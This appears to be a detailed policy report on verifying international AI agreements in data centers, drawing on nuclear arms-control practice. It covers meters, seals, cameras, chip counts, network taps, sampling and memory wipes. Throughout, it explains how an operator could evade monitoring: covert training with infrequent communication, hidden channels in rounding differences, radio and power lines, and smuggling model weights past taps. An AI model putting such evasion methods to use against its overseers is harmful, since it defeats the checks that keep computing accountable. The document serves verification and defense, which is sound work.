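The verifier fears that the operator has altered a meter to report less electricity than flows through it. The operator fears that the meter secretly collects other information, or could be used to sabotage the equipment around it. Arms control specialists call the verifier's reassurance authentication and the operator's reassurance certification. Authentication in this sense covers more than proof of where data came from. Tolk (2007), of Sandia, defined it as the procedures for verifying that equipment functions as specified and that nobody has modified it in a way that compromises the results. Certification is how the host, the country under inspection, satisfies itself that the equipment is safe and reveals no secrets.

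Authenticating a meter for the inspectors and certifying it for the host are each fairly easy alone. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) points out that the two tasks conflict because each side wants to be the last to examine the equipment in private. The host can alter the readings if it has the meter last, and the inspectors can add a transmitter if they do.

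New START, the US-Russian treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, favored the host in its rules for inspection equipment. Inspectors had to send their equipment 30 days ahead, and the host could spend eight hours partly dismantling it with an inspector present. The host also stored the equipment between uses (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*). This was tolerable because the equipment consisted of simple neutron counters, which inspectors used mainly to confirm that certain objects contained no nuclear material. They tested the counters with a radioactive source and did little or nothing to check the software for tampering.

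Confirming that a warhead is genuine takes a more capable instrument, which measures secret properties but displays only "pass" or "fail". Laboratories have built several of these "information barriers" since the early 1990s. Kütt and Glaser (2019) reviewed them in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* and concluded that almost thirty years of work had produced no system that both sides would accept. The designers generally aimed for simplicity, but most ended up with complex hardware or software, which is hard to prove free of hidden switches.

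More careful inspection would not be enough. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites a demonstration in which researchers hid a flaw in a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon. Because they didn't add circuitry or change the layout, the flaw was nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Taking a chip apart to look for such flaws also destroys it, and even if inspectors find none, they can't be certain that the chip still in the meter is free of them.

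In a passage quoted by Cankaya, Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues wrote in *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016) that there was no accepted way to prove an electronic system free of vulnerabilities. They proposed protecting a warhead's secrets by physical means, without relying on electronics or software. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Philippe, Goldston and colleagues demonstrated a non-electronic way to confirm that two objects are identical without revealing their design.

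AI monitoring can't easily avoid electronics, since the readings have to be recorded and analyzed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that any of the many companies in the chip supply chain, such as NVIDIA, TSMC, Micron and Intel, could have introduced vulnerabilities. According to the paper, it is unclear what would give two rival states confidence in the same hardware. Cankaya says each side should distrust every chip that was not made and assembled in its own country, even after inspecting it.

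### Instruments that rivals could share

Cankaya therefore recommends giving up the search for a chip that both sides trust. Each side would rely on its own chips, and the two sides would share only simple analog parts. One such part is an optical splitter, made by fusing two glass fibres so that light entering one comes out of both. It contains no logic that anyone could corrupt, and both sides can examine it under a microscope. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network recorder that uses these splitters.

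A power meter could follow the same principle. The part that clamps around the cable can be just a coil of wire on a core. Both sides could X-ray it and connect their own recorders to it. If the operator altered its recorder to read low, the verifier's recorder would show a higher reading. A splitter would give the operator a copy of everything the verifier's recorder sent out, so the operator would notice if it sent anything besides readings.

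Power readings are harder to compare than digital data because two untampered meters rarely agree to the last digit. A tampered meter could use that digit to carry a message. One spare bit per reading, at ten readings a second, adds up to about three megabytes in 28 days, enough to hold many passwords. The parties could release only a rounded figure on which both recorders agree. When the recorders disagree, the cause may be cheating or a broken part. Cankaya recommends using at least three computers to analyze confidential records, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. The parties would also agree on a maximum number of faults, since a device rigged to fail could leak one bit with each failure.

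MacArthur's team at Los Alamos had another solution to the problem of who examines the equipment last. The two sides design an instrument together and make several identical copies. The host examines them all in private. The inspectors then choose one copy at random to use, and at least one more to take home and dismantle. The rest stay under joint seal as spares.

Suppose there are ten copies, and the inspectors put one in use and take another home. If the host has altered all ten, the inspectors are sure to find out. The host's odds of success are best if it alters five, which gives a 28% chance that the copy in use is altered and the one taken home is sound. Even then, there is a 50% chance that the inspectors take home an altered copy. If they take three copies home, the host's best chance of success falls to 13%.

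Random checks work even better in a data center, because hiding a large training run would mean altering many meters. In a hall with a meter on each of 1,250 servers, hiding the work of a tenth of them would mean altering 125 meters. If inspectors dismantled 30 meters at random, they would find at least one of the 125 about 96% of the time. This assumes that dismantling a meter reveals the alteration, which is reasonable for an added component but not for a flaw in a chip's silicon.

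Baker and colleagues would give the operator similar rights, letting it scan the verifier's devices and take apart a random sample to look for hidden functions. They would also have all parties use the same simple, openly published designs, so that both sides could compare a dismantled device with the plans.

Inspectors can also test an instrument without opening it. Vavrek's team ran a radiation detector through a random series of settings, recorded the output, and later repeated the series. An untampered detector should give the same results apart from random noise, and the test exposed both kinds of tampering the team tried. The inspectors have to keep the series secret so the host cannot prepare for it. They could test a power meter with a secret series of known electric currents.

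For digital parts that both sides must trust, Kütt and Glaser suggest using very old chips. They built an information barrier around an Apple IIe computer, whose 1970s processor has about 4,200 transistors, compared with billions in a modern one. Enthusiasts have reconstructed the processor's complete circuit, and it is implausible that its designers planned to defeat warhead inspections decades later. The prototype could detect subtle differences in radiation within two or three minutes. The processor runs at a million cycles a second, so it would have 100,000 cycles to handle each reading from a power meter that takes ten readings a second. It would be far too slow for a 400-gigabit network cable, which would deliver 400,000 bits per cycle.

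The cable leaving the instrument needs protection too. An optical isolator lets light through in only one direction. Cankaya would also omit the laser at the receiving end and the light detector at the sending end, and let the operator watch for any signal going the wrong way. But a one-way cable is of limited use if the instrument can signal by radio or through its power cord. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) covers defences against such hidden channels, and Cankaya's draft recommends power-line filters and jamming. The draft leaves open how to power the network recorders.

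### What the readings give away

Even an instrument that works as intended can reveal secrets. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* cites experiments in which observers worked out a model's architecture from a GPU's magnetic field. The energy a chip uses also depends partly on the numbers it multiplies, so a fast enough recording of power use might in principle contain traces of users' text. A network recorder can capture the text directly, because questions and answers may pass through it. Operators have good reason to refuse a rival state access to such detailed recordings.

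Slow sampling removes much of the danger. Suppose a training step takes one second and the model has 100 layers. The chips work through the layers once forward and once backward, so each layer takes about 5 milliseconds per pass. A power reading averaged over 100 milliseconds blends about 20 of these layer passes together. The operator should not have to rely on the verifier's chip to sample slowly. A simple electrical filter in front of the recorder can smooth out the fast changes instead, and both sides can inspect it. The readings would still show when the operator trains and how long each step takes, which competitors might like to know. The verifier would also lose fast detail that could help expose disguised work.

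Another option is to process the data on site, so that only the conclusions leave the building. Baker's team suggests following IAEA practice, in which inspectors read an instrument's records at the facility under the owner's supervision. The instruments could then stay disconnected from the internet, which would also keep the verifier from sending them commands. However, the verifier would have to wait until the next visit for the data. If a computer on site does the analysis instead, both sides have to trust that computer.

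Some sensors could send only an alarm. In Cankaya's design, sensors in the data center monitor the servers for suspicious radio or sound signals and send the verifier nothing unless they detect a violation. The verifier would also need a regular all-clear, since otherwise it could not distinguish a broken sensor from one that had detected no violation. One yes-or-no message an hour adds up to 672 bits in 28 days, about one line of text.

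However, from an alarm alone, the verifier cannot tell whether someone cheated or a part failed. Information barriers have the same drawback. MacArthur and his co-authors noted that a barrier that protects the host's secrets well also keeps inspectors from the evidence they need just as well. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on how much more the operator must disclose at each stage of an investigation. These measures seem to answer most of the secrecy objection to slow power meters, but less of the objection to network recorders and magnetic sensors, which are useful because of the detail they capture.

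### Why someone still has to watch the hardware

All these safeguards fail if the operator can secretly rewire or replace the instruments. Vavrek's team assumes that a state could get past most existing seals, locks and passwords undetected. Cankaya calls seals, cameras and unclonable materials a "helpful layer of defense", but thinks full protection against a highly capable adversary is unlikely in the near future, if ever. The draft therefore assumes that cameras, sensors or vetted guards watch the hardware for as long as it is in place. They would monitor who enters, what equipment they touch, and the cables to the verifier's instruments. Inspectors would check any seals occasionally and at random.

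Each layer can be imperfect and still deter cheating, because an operator that wants to cheat secretly has to avoid detection every time. If each seal had an independent one-in-three chance of revealing tampering, an operator that opened ten sealed racks would escape notice less than 2% of the time. But an operator could practise in private until it had a method that worked every time, and then more seals would add no protection. A camera on the aisle could still record someone at the racks.

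## Proposals for seals and cameras in a server hall

All schemes for sealing and filming server halls are still proposals. Like nuclear safeguards, they begin with a count. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect violations, including sending inspectors into data centers to assess their size. It adds that for inspections to detect forbidden training too, the chips will probably have to log their own activity. Later proposals add seals, cameras and other sensors, but these also reveal more about the hardware than about its use.

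### Counting the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that operators register every AI chip and its location with a central regulator, and update the register whenever they sell one. Inspectors would then check a random sample. If an operator declares 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 1,000 of them to another building, inspectors who check 300 declared positions at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one chip missing.

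The operator could fill the gaps with dummies. An ordinary serial number would not expose them, because anyone can copy it. The survey therefore suggests giving each chip an identity that is hard to copy, such as a secret cryptographic key stored in the hardware. Many AI chips already have something like this, but it is unclear whether it would withstand an attack by a state.

The count also has to cover the whole building. Baker and colleagues would use the IAEA's practice of design information verification, in which inspectors check a facility's plans and visit during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms or piping. They would also track random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, which would make it harder to assemble a secret cluster elsewhere.

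Harack and colleagues expect this work to need inspectors heavily at the start but only occasionally afterwards. Inspectors would return when the operator wanted to replace or rearrange equipment, when the verifier demanded an inspection, or for random checks. Between visits, seals and cameras would have to show that the count was still correct.

### Spare chips and racks that are switched off

A chip in a storeroom has no power, cooling or network connection. If an inspector seals the storeroom and later finds the seal intact, the chips inside have done no computing. A sealed storeroom is the closest equivalent in a data center to a sealed drum of uranium, though this check is only as reliable as the seal. Because technicians need spares, the operator could keep a few dozen chips in an open cabinet and the rest in sealed crates, opening one crate at a time.

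*Mechanisms to Verify* suggests that an operator could unplug its AI chips in an emergency or during a transition, while cameras or inspectors confirm that they stay unplugged. The operator could even take the chips out of the racks and stack them on a table. Alternatively, inspectors could seal the rack door and the disconnected power sockets. They would have to seal every supply, because a rack with one live cable can still run.

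An operator could also cut all power to a building, including its backup supply. The verifier could confirm this from outside with a power meter and perhaps thermal imaging. But cutting the power would also stop any ordinary servers in the building, which is a reason to house AI chips separately.

Sealing a rack that is switched off provides strong evidence, but the chips can't be used while it is sealed. A rack of 72 GPUs that stays off for 28 days loses 48,384 GPU-hours. The survey describes a general shutdown as undesirable because AI systems may be earning a lot of money or supporting critical services. Sealing a rack makes more sense during a short pause, or for new chips that arrive before the parties have agreed on how to monitor them.

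### Racks that are running

Suppose an inspector seals a second 72-GPU rack beside the first but leaves it running. After 28 days, both seals are intact and the first rack has done no computing, but the second may have done up to 48,384 GPU-hours. All of that could have been forbidden training, because the operator can change the workload remotely. A camera in the aisle would show the same closed door whatever the rack was running.

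A seal on a running rack therefore shows only that nobody has opened it. This still has some value, because it means nobody has swapped the chips or added a cable inside.

Baker's team classes cameras as a supplementary measure, its category for methods that either are too narrow to complete any of the main verification tasks or can clearly be bypassed. Cameras would watch the chips and guard the verifier's other equipment.

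Harack's team would add infrared cameras, acoustic detectors, radar and accelerometers. Together these could detect tampering but not what the chips compute, which the team counts as an advantage. An operator that fears espionage could accept such sensors more readily than a network recorder. The team argues that this monitoring, if done correctly, would not affect the operator's security. That claim is more plausible for a seal than for a microphone beside a server, and the team also warns in the same report that video, acoustic and electromagnetic data can create vulnerabilities.

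### Unused ports and cables between groups of servers

An operator could bypass the verifier's recorder by running a cable from an empty network port. Inspectors could plug and seal each unused port, and an intact seal would show that nobody had used it. This would inconvenience the operator little, since it was not using those ports anyway.

Sealing ports doesn't stop radio signals, though. Harack and colleagues point out that communications hardware becomes easier to hide as it shrinks, and that a small drone might carry it into a building. *Mechanisms to Verify* suggests putting groups of chips in Faraday cages, metal enclosures that block radio waves.

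Seals and cameras can do more when they cover the cables between groups of servers, because the speed of those cables limits what the chips can do together. The survey proposes dividing a hall into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections within each pod but only a very slow connection to other pods. Inspectors and cameras would confirm that the arrangement stayed in place, without seeing the operator's code.

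This works because training and inference send very different amounts of data between pods. In the most common way of spreading training across pods, the pods exchange their proposed changes to the model's parameters at the end of every step. The survey's example is the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, a pod must send and receive about 810 gigabytes per exchange. With one exchange every 6.2 seconds, that requires about 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. A pod that answers users' questions needs about 85 kilobytes a second for the incoming text, less than a millionth as much.

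A limit of one megabit (125 kilobytes) a second would let the questions through, but a single exchange of training data would take 75 days. The survey presents its numbers as illustrations, but it calls for limits strict enough to make a large training run take about 100 times as long.

Loading a model of that size into a pod would also take 75 days, so the survey suggests a physical switch that allows full speed occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. At 400 gigabits a second, loading would take about 16 seconds. An operator who left the switch at full speed for five minutes could complete about 18 training exchanges, compared with nearly 28,000 in an unrestricted run over 48 hours. A camera would therefore need to record when someone moved the switch and how long it stayed at full speed.

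Better training methods are the main threat to this scheme. Developers can compress the data they exchange or let pods train longer between exchanges. At one bit per parameter, an exchange over the slow connection would take less than five days, which a run designed to exchange data rarely might tolerate. The survey acknowledges that such advances could make the limits ineffective. The limits could also obstruct permitted work, since images and video need far more bandwidth than text. A single pod could still train a smaller model.

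Even so, this is the best case for using seals and cameras on running machines, because they could show that the hardware's arrangement made one kind of computing impractically slow.

### Doors and loading bays

Joint monitoring of the gates would let inspectors keep a running balance of chips. Suppose they count 100,000 on 2 January, and by 1 February the gate records show 1,200 arriving and 1,150 leaving. There should now be 100,050. If inspectors find only 99,950, either 100 chips have left without a record or someone miscounted. The footage would help them find out which.

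A server is hard to carry out unnoticed, but a single chip might fit in a bag, so the checks would have to cover staff as well as trucks. The checks matter because a missing chip is difficult to find. From a distance, AI chips look much like other computer hardware and give off nothing as distinctive as radiation. The survey suggests moving AI chips into fewer data centers, which would leave fewer gates to watch. Companies could still own their chips and use them there, as cloud customers use rented machines.

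Gate cameras would also help the verifier set an upper limit on how much computing the building could do, by showing that no extra chips had come in.

### The verifier's own meters

Baker and colleagues suggest placing electricity meters in tamper-evident housings on the units that distribute power to each server. Inspectors would routinely examine a random sample of the housings, and cameras would provide a second check. An intact housing would suggest that nobody had tampered with the meter inside. This matters because an intact meter can record a running rack's activity, which a seal on the rack's door cannot do.

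Even a meter that works correctly misses power that reaches the server through a hidden cable or from an unmetered backup generator. Baker's team proposes that inspectors look for both, and compare the metered power with the building's electrical equipment, cooling equipment and heat output. It would also be sensible to seal the point where the sensor clamps onto the cable and to film the cable's route.

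### Repairs

Uranium can sit in a drum for years, but servers break down often, and technicians have to open them. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions and attributed about 78% of them, or roughly six a day, to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

At the same rate, a data center with 100,000 chips would have about 37 hardware problems a day, or 13,500 a year. This is a rough guide to how often someone would need to open a rack. It could be too high, because restarting a machine can clear some faults, or too low, because some repairs, such as replacing a broken fan, might not interrupt the run. The figures are from 2024, and newer hardware may be more or less reliable. Half the estimate would be about 18 openings a day, and double would be 74.

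Harack and colleagues say that replacing parts in a sealed pod would put verification at risk unless an inspector oversaw the work, and they call for research into what this would cost. If each repair took 45 minutes, 37 repairs a day would require about 28 hours of escorting. If each inspector escorted technicians for six hours per shift, that would take five inspectors a day, or a staff of seven to cover weekends. Their salaries would be trivial compared with the cost of 100,000 AI chips. The operator would be more likely to object to having foreign inspectors in the hall every day.

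The operator could instead do all repairs on one day a week. If each fault disabled a server with eight GPUs, about 2% of the chips would be out of use just before the repair day, and about 1% on average. But inspectors would then have about 259 repairs to handle at once, enough to occupy 32 inspectors for a full shift. Waiting 28 days between repair days would leave up to 8% of the chips idle. Harack's team considers a similar approach for small data centers sealed inside shipping containers, where the operator would install extra capacity and plan for a certain rate of failure.

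**Filmed repairs.** The operator's own technicians could make the repairs in front of the verifier's cameras. This would produce about 780 hours of footage in 28 days, which software could help sort. But a technician's back might block the view, and a camera can't distinguish a sound replacement board from an altered one. The operator could keep the broken parts, about 1,000 in 28 days, in a sealed bin for inspectors to compare with the footage. The technicians are also a safeguard, since Baker's team counts maintenance staff among the people who could report a violation.

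**Resealing by the operator.** After a filmed repair, the technician could fit a new seal from a numbered stock supplied by the verifier. If each repair broke one seal, the data center would use about 13,500 a year, not far below the IAEA's worldwide total of roughly 16,000 metal cap seals a year. The operator would also hold hundreds of genuine, unused seals and could fit one after opening a rack illicitly, so inspectors would have to match every used seal to a filmed repair and count the rest. Electronic seals would be more practical, because technicians could close them again and inspectors could compare the seals' record of openings with the repair log.

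**Sealing only selected points.** The verifier could leave running racks unsealed and seal only spare chips, racks that are switched off, unused ports, meter housings and the connections between pods. Technicians would rarely need to open most of these. Network switches and cables caused 35 of the 419 interruptions in Meta's run. At that rate, 100,000 chips would have about four such interruptions a day, and only some would involve the connections between pods.

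If only selected points are sealed, someone could swap a chip inside a running rack without breaking a seal, and the verifier would have to rely on aisle cameras, gate records and recounts to notice. That drawback seems acceptable because a seal on a running rack reveals little. If every rack were sealed, an illicit opening would be one among more than 1,000 legitimate ones in 28 days. Sealing only selected points might reduce that number to about 100, few enough for inspectors to check each opening against the footage.

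## Proposals for recording network traffic between visits

Network traffic reveals much more about a running rack's work than a seal or camera can, and two instruments could record it. A traffic meter counts how many bytes pass along a cable and when. A network tap copies the traffic and, in most proposals, turns it into short fingerprints that a verifier can check later. The meter is simpler and reveals fewer secrets, but only the tap can help establish what the work was. Nobody has yet used either to verify compliance with an AI agreement.

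### The cables in an AI data center

The traffic an instrument can record depends on which cable it is attached to. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* distinguishes the link to the outside world from two networks inside the building. A storage network connects the servers to the disks, and a much faster compute network connects the GPUs to each other. The compute network uses optical fibre over longer distances and often copper within a rack.

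| Link | What training sends | What inference sends | Estimated cost of taps, as a share of the data center's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside link | Commands, logs, training data, the finished model | Users' requests and the model's answers | Under 0.01% |
| Storage network | Training data and checkpoints | The model, when servers load it | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Optical links between groups of GPUs | Parameter updates, usually at every step | Little, if each group holds a whole copy of the model | 0.2% to 1.5% |
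| Copper links inside a rack | Intermediate results, many times per step | Intermediate results, for every piece of text | No estimate; chip makers would have to help |

Cankaya made the cost estimates and also calculated the outside traffic from 256 GPUs serving a chatbot. These GPUs would produce about 385,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. Each token is sent with labels and formatting that bring it to about 250 bytes, for a total of 96 megabytes a second. Inside the building, each GPU in such a group typically has its own 400-gigabit link. Together those links can carry 12.8 terabytes a second, more than 130,000 times the outside traffic.

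### What counting bytes can show

A meter on the cables between groups of GPUs would easily detect the traffic from ordinary training, such as the 131 gigabytes a second in the Llama 3.1 example. A meter on the storage network would record a burst of at least 810 gigabytes whenever the operator saved a checkpoint of that model. Encryption would hide the contents of the traffic but not the number of bytes.

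A low traffic count is better evidence than a high one, because an operator can always send dummy data to raise the count but cannot train without exchanging the data its training method requires. If the count stays low for 28 days, the verifier can rule out ordinary training across groups. A high count may mean only that the operator was moving files or doing permitted training.

Training methods that require only infrequent communication weaken this evidence, just as they weaken limits on bandwidth. DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, lets each group of chips train alone for hundreds of steps before the groups exchange updates. In their tests, it matched ordinary training with 500 times less communication. In January 2025, the company's researchers described Streaming DiLoCo, a version that sends the updates a portion at a time and uses only four bits for each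 number. It needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

If the Llama run exchanged updates only every 500 steps, at four bits per parameter, each group would send about 200 gigabytes every 52 minutes. Spread evenly, that is 65 megabytes a second. 256 GPUs send more than that, 96 megabytes a second, when they answer users, so a byte count could not distinguish training from answering users. This is an extrapolation, since those tests used models with at most a few billion parameters, far fewer than Llama 3.1 has.

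Most of the 96 megabytes, however, is packaging. A token needs only about 18 bits, so without the packaging the chatbot's output would fall below one megabyte a second, and disguised training would be noticeable again. A verifier that relied on meters would therefore want the agreement to limit how much packaging the operator adds to its answers. Like a bandwidth limit, a meter between groups would also miss a model small enough to train inside one group.

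### How a network tap would record the work

A tap can use a hash to provide evidence about the content of the work without revealing it to the verifier. A hash is a fingerprint of data, typically 32 bytes long however much data goes into it. Changing a single bit of the data produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly find other data with the same hash, so handing over a hash commits the operator to the original data.

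Cankaya's draft for MIRI describes a complete system built on such hash commitments. For a single question from a user, it would work like this:

1. The question enters a group of servers over the tapped link, and the answer leaves the same way. The tap receives a copy of both, mixed in with everything else on the link.
2. The tap divides the traffic into batches and computes a hash of each. It makes no attempt to interpret the contents, which keeps its design simple enough to check.
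3. Only the hashes go to the verifier. The operator receives the same hashes through an optical splitter and recomputes them, to make sure that the tap is sending nothing else. Each side records when the hashes arrive, because a timestamp from the tap could carry a hidden message in its last digits.
4. The operator stores the original data, or whatever it needs to reproduce them. It also keeps a list of what each range of hashes contains, such as a file download or an answer to a user.
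5. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator feeds the matching data into an isolated computer room at the data center, along with the model and the settings it used.
6. Computers in the room hash the data again and check the result against the verifier's copy. They then re-run the work and compare the new output with the recorded one.
7. Software checks whether the work obeyed the agreement, and both sides receive the verdict in a short, agreed form.

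The two sides distrust each other's electronics, so each relies on its own computers in the room. Re-running a large model, however, takes powerful chips that neither side can fully check. The draft proposes giving those chips the inputs but not the recorded output, so that a corrupted chip can't copy the expected answer.

If the operator cannot produce data that match a hash, it fails the check. If the data match but the re-run gives a different output, the operator may have lied about the work or the settings, or there may be a technical fault. If the computers in the room produce different results, they release no verdict and the parties investigate.

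This suits the time between visits because the hash fixes the record when the work happens. Suppose the operator sends a forbidden model out of the building on 9 March, and the verifier asks about that day's traffic on 1 April. The operator cannot hand over invented chatbot answers, because they would not match the hashes the verifier has held for three weeks. It would have had to disguise the model as chatbot answers by 9 March, and the disguised data would have to pass a re-run. The verifier can also re-examine old records with better software, so the operator would have to anticipate tests that did not exist when it cheated.

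Hashes keep text secret only if the text is hard to guess. If each hash covers a single token in a standard wrapper, the verifier can compute hashes for all 200,000 or so possible tokens in advance and match them against the operator's hashes to recover the text. Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet, or computing one hash for every hundred packets.

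### How many records to check

Checking every record would mean repeating all of the data center's work, but a fairly small random sample is enough. If a fraction *f* of the records is false, a single random draw misses them with probability 1 − *f*, and a verifier who draws *n* records catches at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If 1% of the records are false, 300 random draws give a 95% chance of catching at least one, as in the search for missing chips. If 0.1% are false, the verifier needs about 3,000 draws for the same chance. The number of draws needed barely depends on the total number of records. In Cankaya's example of a fleet of 200,000 GPUs handling 17 billion requests a day, 3,000 draws would mean re-running about one request in 5.7 million.

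A short violation in a long gap is harder to find. If the operator cheats on only one day out of 28, and a tenth of that day's records are false, *f* is about 0.36% over the whole period. 100 draws would then give only a 30% chance of catching a false record, and the verifier would need 838 to reach 95%. But if a camera had failed that day, the verifier could take all its draws from that day's records and would need only 29 to reach 95%.

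Training steps take more computation to repeat than chatbot answers. If one step takes 16,384 GPUs six seconds, a rack of 72 similar GPUs would need about 23 minutes at the same efficiency. At that rate, 300 steps would take nearly five days. This is slow but feasible, because the checking does not have to keep up with the data center.

The formula assumes that a re-run always exposes a false record and never wrongly flags a true one. If one in 1,000 re-runs of true records failed to match, a sample of 3,000 would produce about three mismatches even if the operator had done nothing wrong. Larger samples therefore require more reliable re-runs. The formula also assumes that the covert work left a record.

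### Work that never crosses the tapped link

An operator could train a forbidden model entirely inside the building. If the only tap is on the outside link, the training may leave no record there. Inspectors could then sample any number of records, find them all accurate, and still miss the training.

Cankaya and colleagues accept this limitation. Their design, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, places a gateway on each link between the data center and the outside world to keep the results of covert work from leaving. To use a forbidden model elsewhere, the operator would have to get hundreds of gigabytes past the gateway. But it could instead run the model inside the building and smuggle out only a few valuable answers, such as a design or a piece of code.

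One response is to compare the declared work with the data center's computing capacity. The verifier re-runs samples of that work to measure how much computing each answer takes, then estimates the total for all declared work. If that total is 60% of what the GPUs could have done, the other 40% is unexplained. The chips may have been idle, because demand for chatbots falls at night. Traffic records alone can't distinguish an idle chip from one doing secret work.

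Another response is to put more taps inside the building. For inference, Cankaya would tap the links between each group of a few hundred chips and the rest of the building. Training needs either a much larger group, perhaps the whole cluster, or taps on the compute and storage networks. The compute network carries too much data to store, so taps there would keep only random samples.

Taps on the compute network would still miss traffic at lower levels. Optical splitters work only on fibre, and a copper link needs an active device that reads the electrical signal and sends it on. Cankaya expects that such devices will take at least a year to reach manufacturing and will need cooperation from the companies that make the switches or signal-boosting chips. The groups of chips that communicate without using the outer network are also growing. Google's can exceed 9,000 chips, so a complete frontier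 training run could take place inside one group, where taps on the links between groups would not record it.

### Work that cannot be repeated exactly

Running the same model on the same question twice can give slightly different results. GPUs round sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total and, occasionally, the token the model picks next. The order can vary because serving software changes how many requests it processes together.

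If the verifier tolerates small differences, the operator can hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the best checking method that allows for rounding still leaves about 0.1 bits of hidden capacity per token. With a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, the operator could smuggle out about 40 megabits a second. That is enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days, or about twelve in a 28-day gap. This rate assumes that the cluster is fully busy and the operator controls every answer, but a tenth of it would still be enough to export one model within the gap.

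The remedy is to make the work exactly repeatable. The operator would record the type of chip, the exact model and software, how it divided the model among chips, and how many requests each chip handled together. Only the number of requests handled together changes while the model is running. Cankaya has built a program that reproduces a GPU's rounding without needing the same GPU, and demonstrated it on Qwen3 4B, a fairly small model with four billion parameters. The program is a proof of concept, and re-running work this way is still slow. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released software that keeps a large model's answers the same however many requests it handles together, reportedly with little loss of speed. The problem looks solvable for inference, at least when the operator cooperates.

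*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, another 2026 proposal, requires the operator to show that a permitted computation predicts the recorded output well, but not necessarily exactly. The better the prediction, the lower the upper limit on how much hidden data the operator could have smuggled out. If exact repetition proves too difficult, this limit is more useful to the verifier than a pass or fail result. The prototype is still at the planning stage.

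The operating system also divides data into network packets differently each time, so the packets may not match the recorded hash even if the model's answer is identical. To avoid this, the operator must either store the traffic as it was sent or use networking software that always divides the data in the same way. Cankaya's draft refers to a successful demonstration across several machines, though its results were not yet public. In an earlier note, Cankaya described simulations of reproducible traffic as promising but in need of further validation.

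### Storage, cost and what exists so far

Storing the outside traffic is affordable. Cankaya and colleagues assume a data center with 100,000 GPUs that sends 200 million tokens a second, each in its own 200-byte packet. A year of this traffic would fill about 1,260 petabytes, or 45,000 large hard drives. Without backup copies, the drives would cost roughly €22.5 million, which is under 1% of the cost of the data center. A verifier storing one hash per packet would need about 15 petabytes for 28 days of traffic. One hash per hundred packets would reduce this to 155 terabytes, which fits on six of the same drives.

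Cankaya estimates that the parts needed to tap the outside links of a 200,000-GPU data center would cost $885,000, even with 100 times the expected traffic. That is little compared with the billions of dollars such a data center costs, so the operator would probably worry more about reliability. A failed tap on the outside link could cut off a service that earns $100,000 a day from each group of 256 GPUs.

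Many of the parts already exist. The German stock exchange uses 60 commercial tapping devices to record and timestamp trading data, and chips that cost about $4,000 can hash traffic at 400 gigabits a second. Researchers at Rice University have built a device that removes hidden messages from the timing and addressing of passing packets. But these systems serve a single owner, and nobody has built the complete two-party device that Cankaya's team proposes. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, roughly 8,000 times too slow for the data center in their example. Dedicated hardware would be much faster, but it would still have to withstand specialists trying to defeat it.

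### Cables without a tap

A 400-gigabit-per-second cable without a network tap could carry a one-terabyte model out of the building in 20 seconds. The scheme therefore depends on sealed ports, cameras and inspections to show that no such cable exists. Cankaya and colleagues assume this physical monitoring is in place and leave its design to others.

Radio, sound and electrical signals in the power supply could also carry data past the taps. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to hold these hidden channels below a few kilobits a second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit a second, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, so taps and shielding can make this very hard. They can't do the same for text the model has written, because 28 days would be long enough to send 300 megabytes, the equivalent of hundreds of books.

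### Checking and wiping memory

Covert training also has to store its parameters and checkpoints somewhere, so Cankaya suggests memory challenges as an optional complement to taps. A memory challenge is a timed question about what a machine has stored. For example, the verifier asks for a few randomly chosen parts of the declared model, and the machine has to return them faster than it could fetch them from elsewhere.

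The timing would have to be very precise, because reading a server's own memory takes around 100 nanoseconds, while fetching the data from another server adds one or two microseconds. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that an instrument on the network can reliably measure this difference between servers.

The verifier can go further and have the operator overwrite all the memory with numbers that cannot be compressed. The verifier then asks for random samples of those numbers. If every answer is correct and arrives in time, the memory had almost no room for anything else. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, reports on tests of this method by the engineering company Amodo Design.

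Sending the numbers over the network would take hours for a full rack, so Amodo has the machine generate them from a short starting value. The machine could then cheat by keeping its old data and recalculating any number the verifier asks for. To prevent this, the method makes each number depend on a long chain of earlier ones. In Amodo's example, a processor can perform about 41,000 of the necessary calculations in the one millisecond allowed for an answer, but recalculating a missing number takes at least 65,536.

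Amodo first tested the method on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, overwriting more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of memory as well as an attached disk. It then measured speeds on a server with NVIDIA H200 GPUs and used them to estimate that wiping the memory of a compute tray in NVIDIA's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes. Disks are much slower to wipe. Filling a single one-terabyte drive took about an hour and 35 minutes, and Amodo estimates that the 15 terabytes of disk storage in a GB200 system could take over 24 hours. A weekly wipe would take up about 0.4% of the operator's computing time if it covered only memory, and 14% if it included the disks. Frequent wipes would therefore be far more practical on servers without their own disks.

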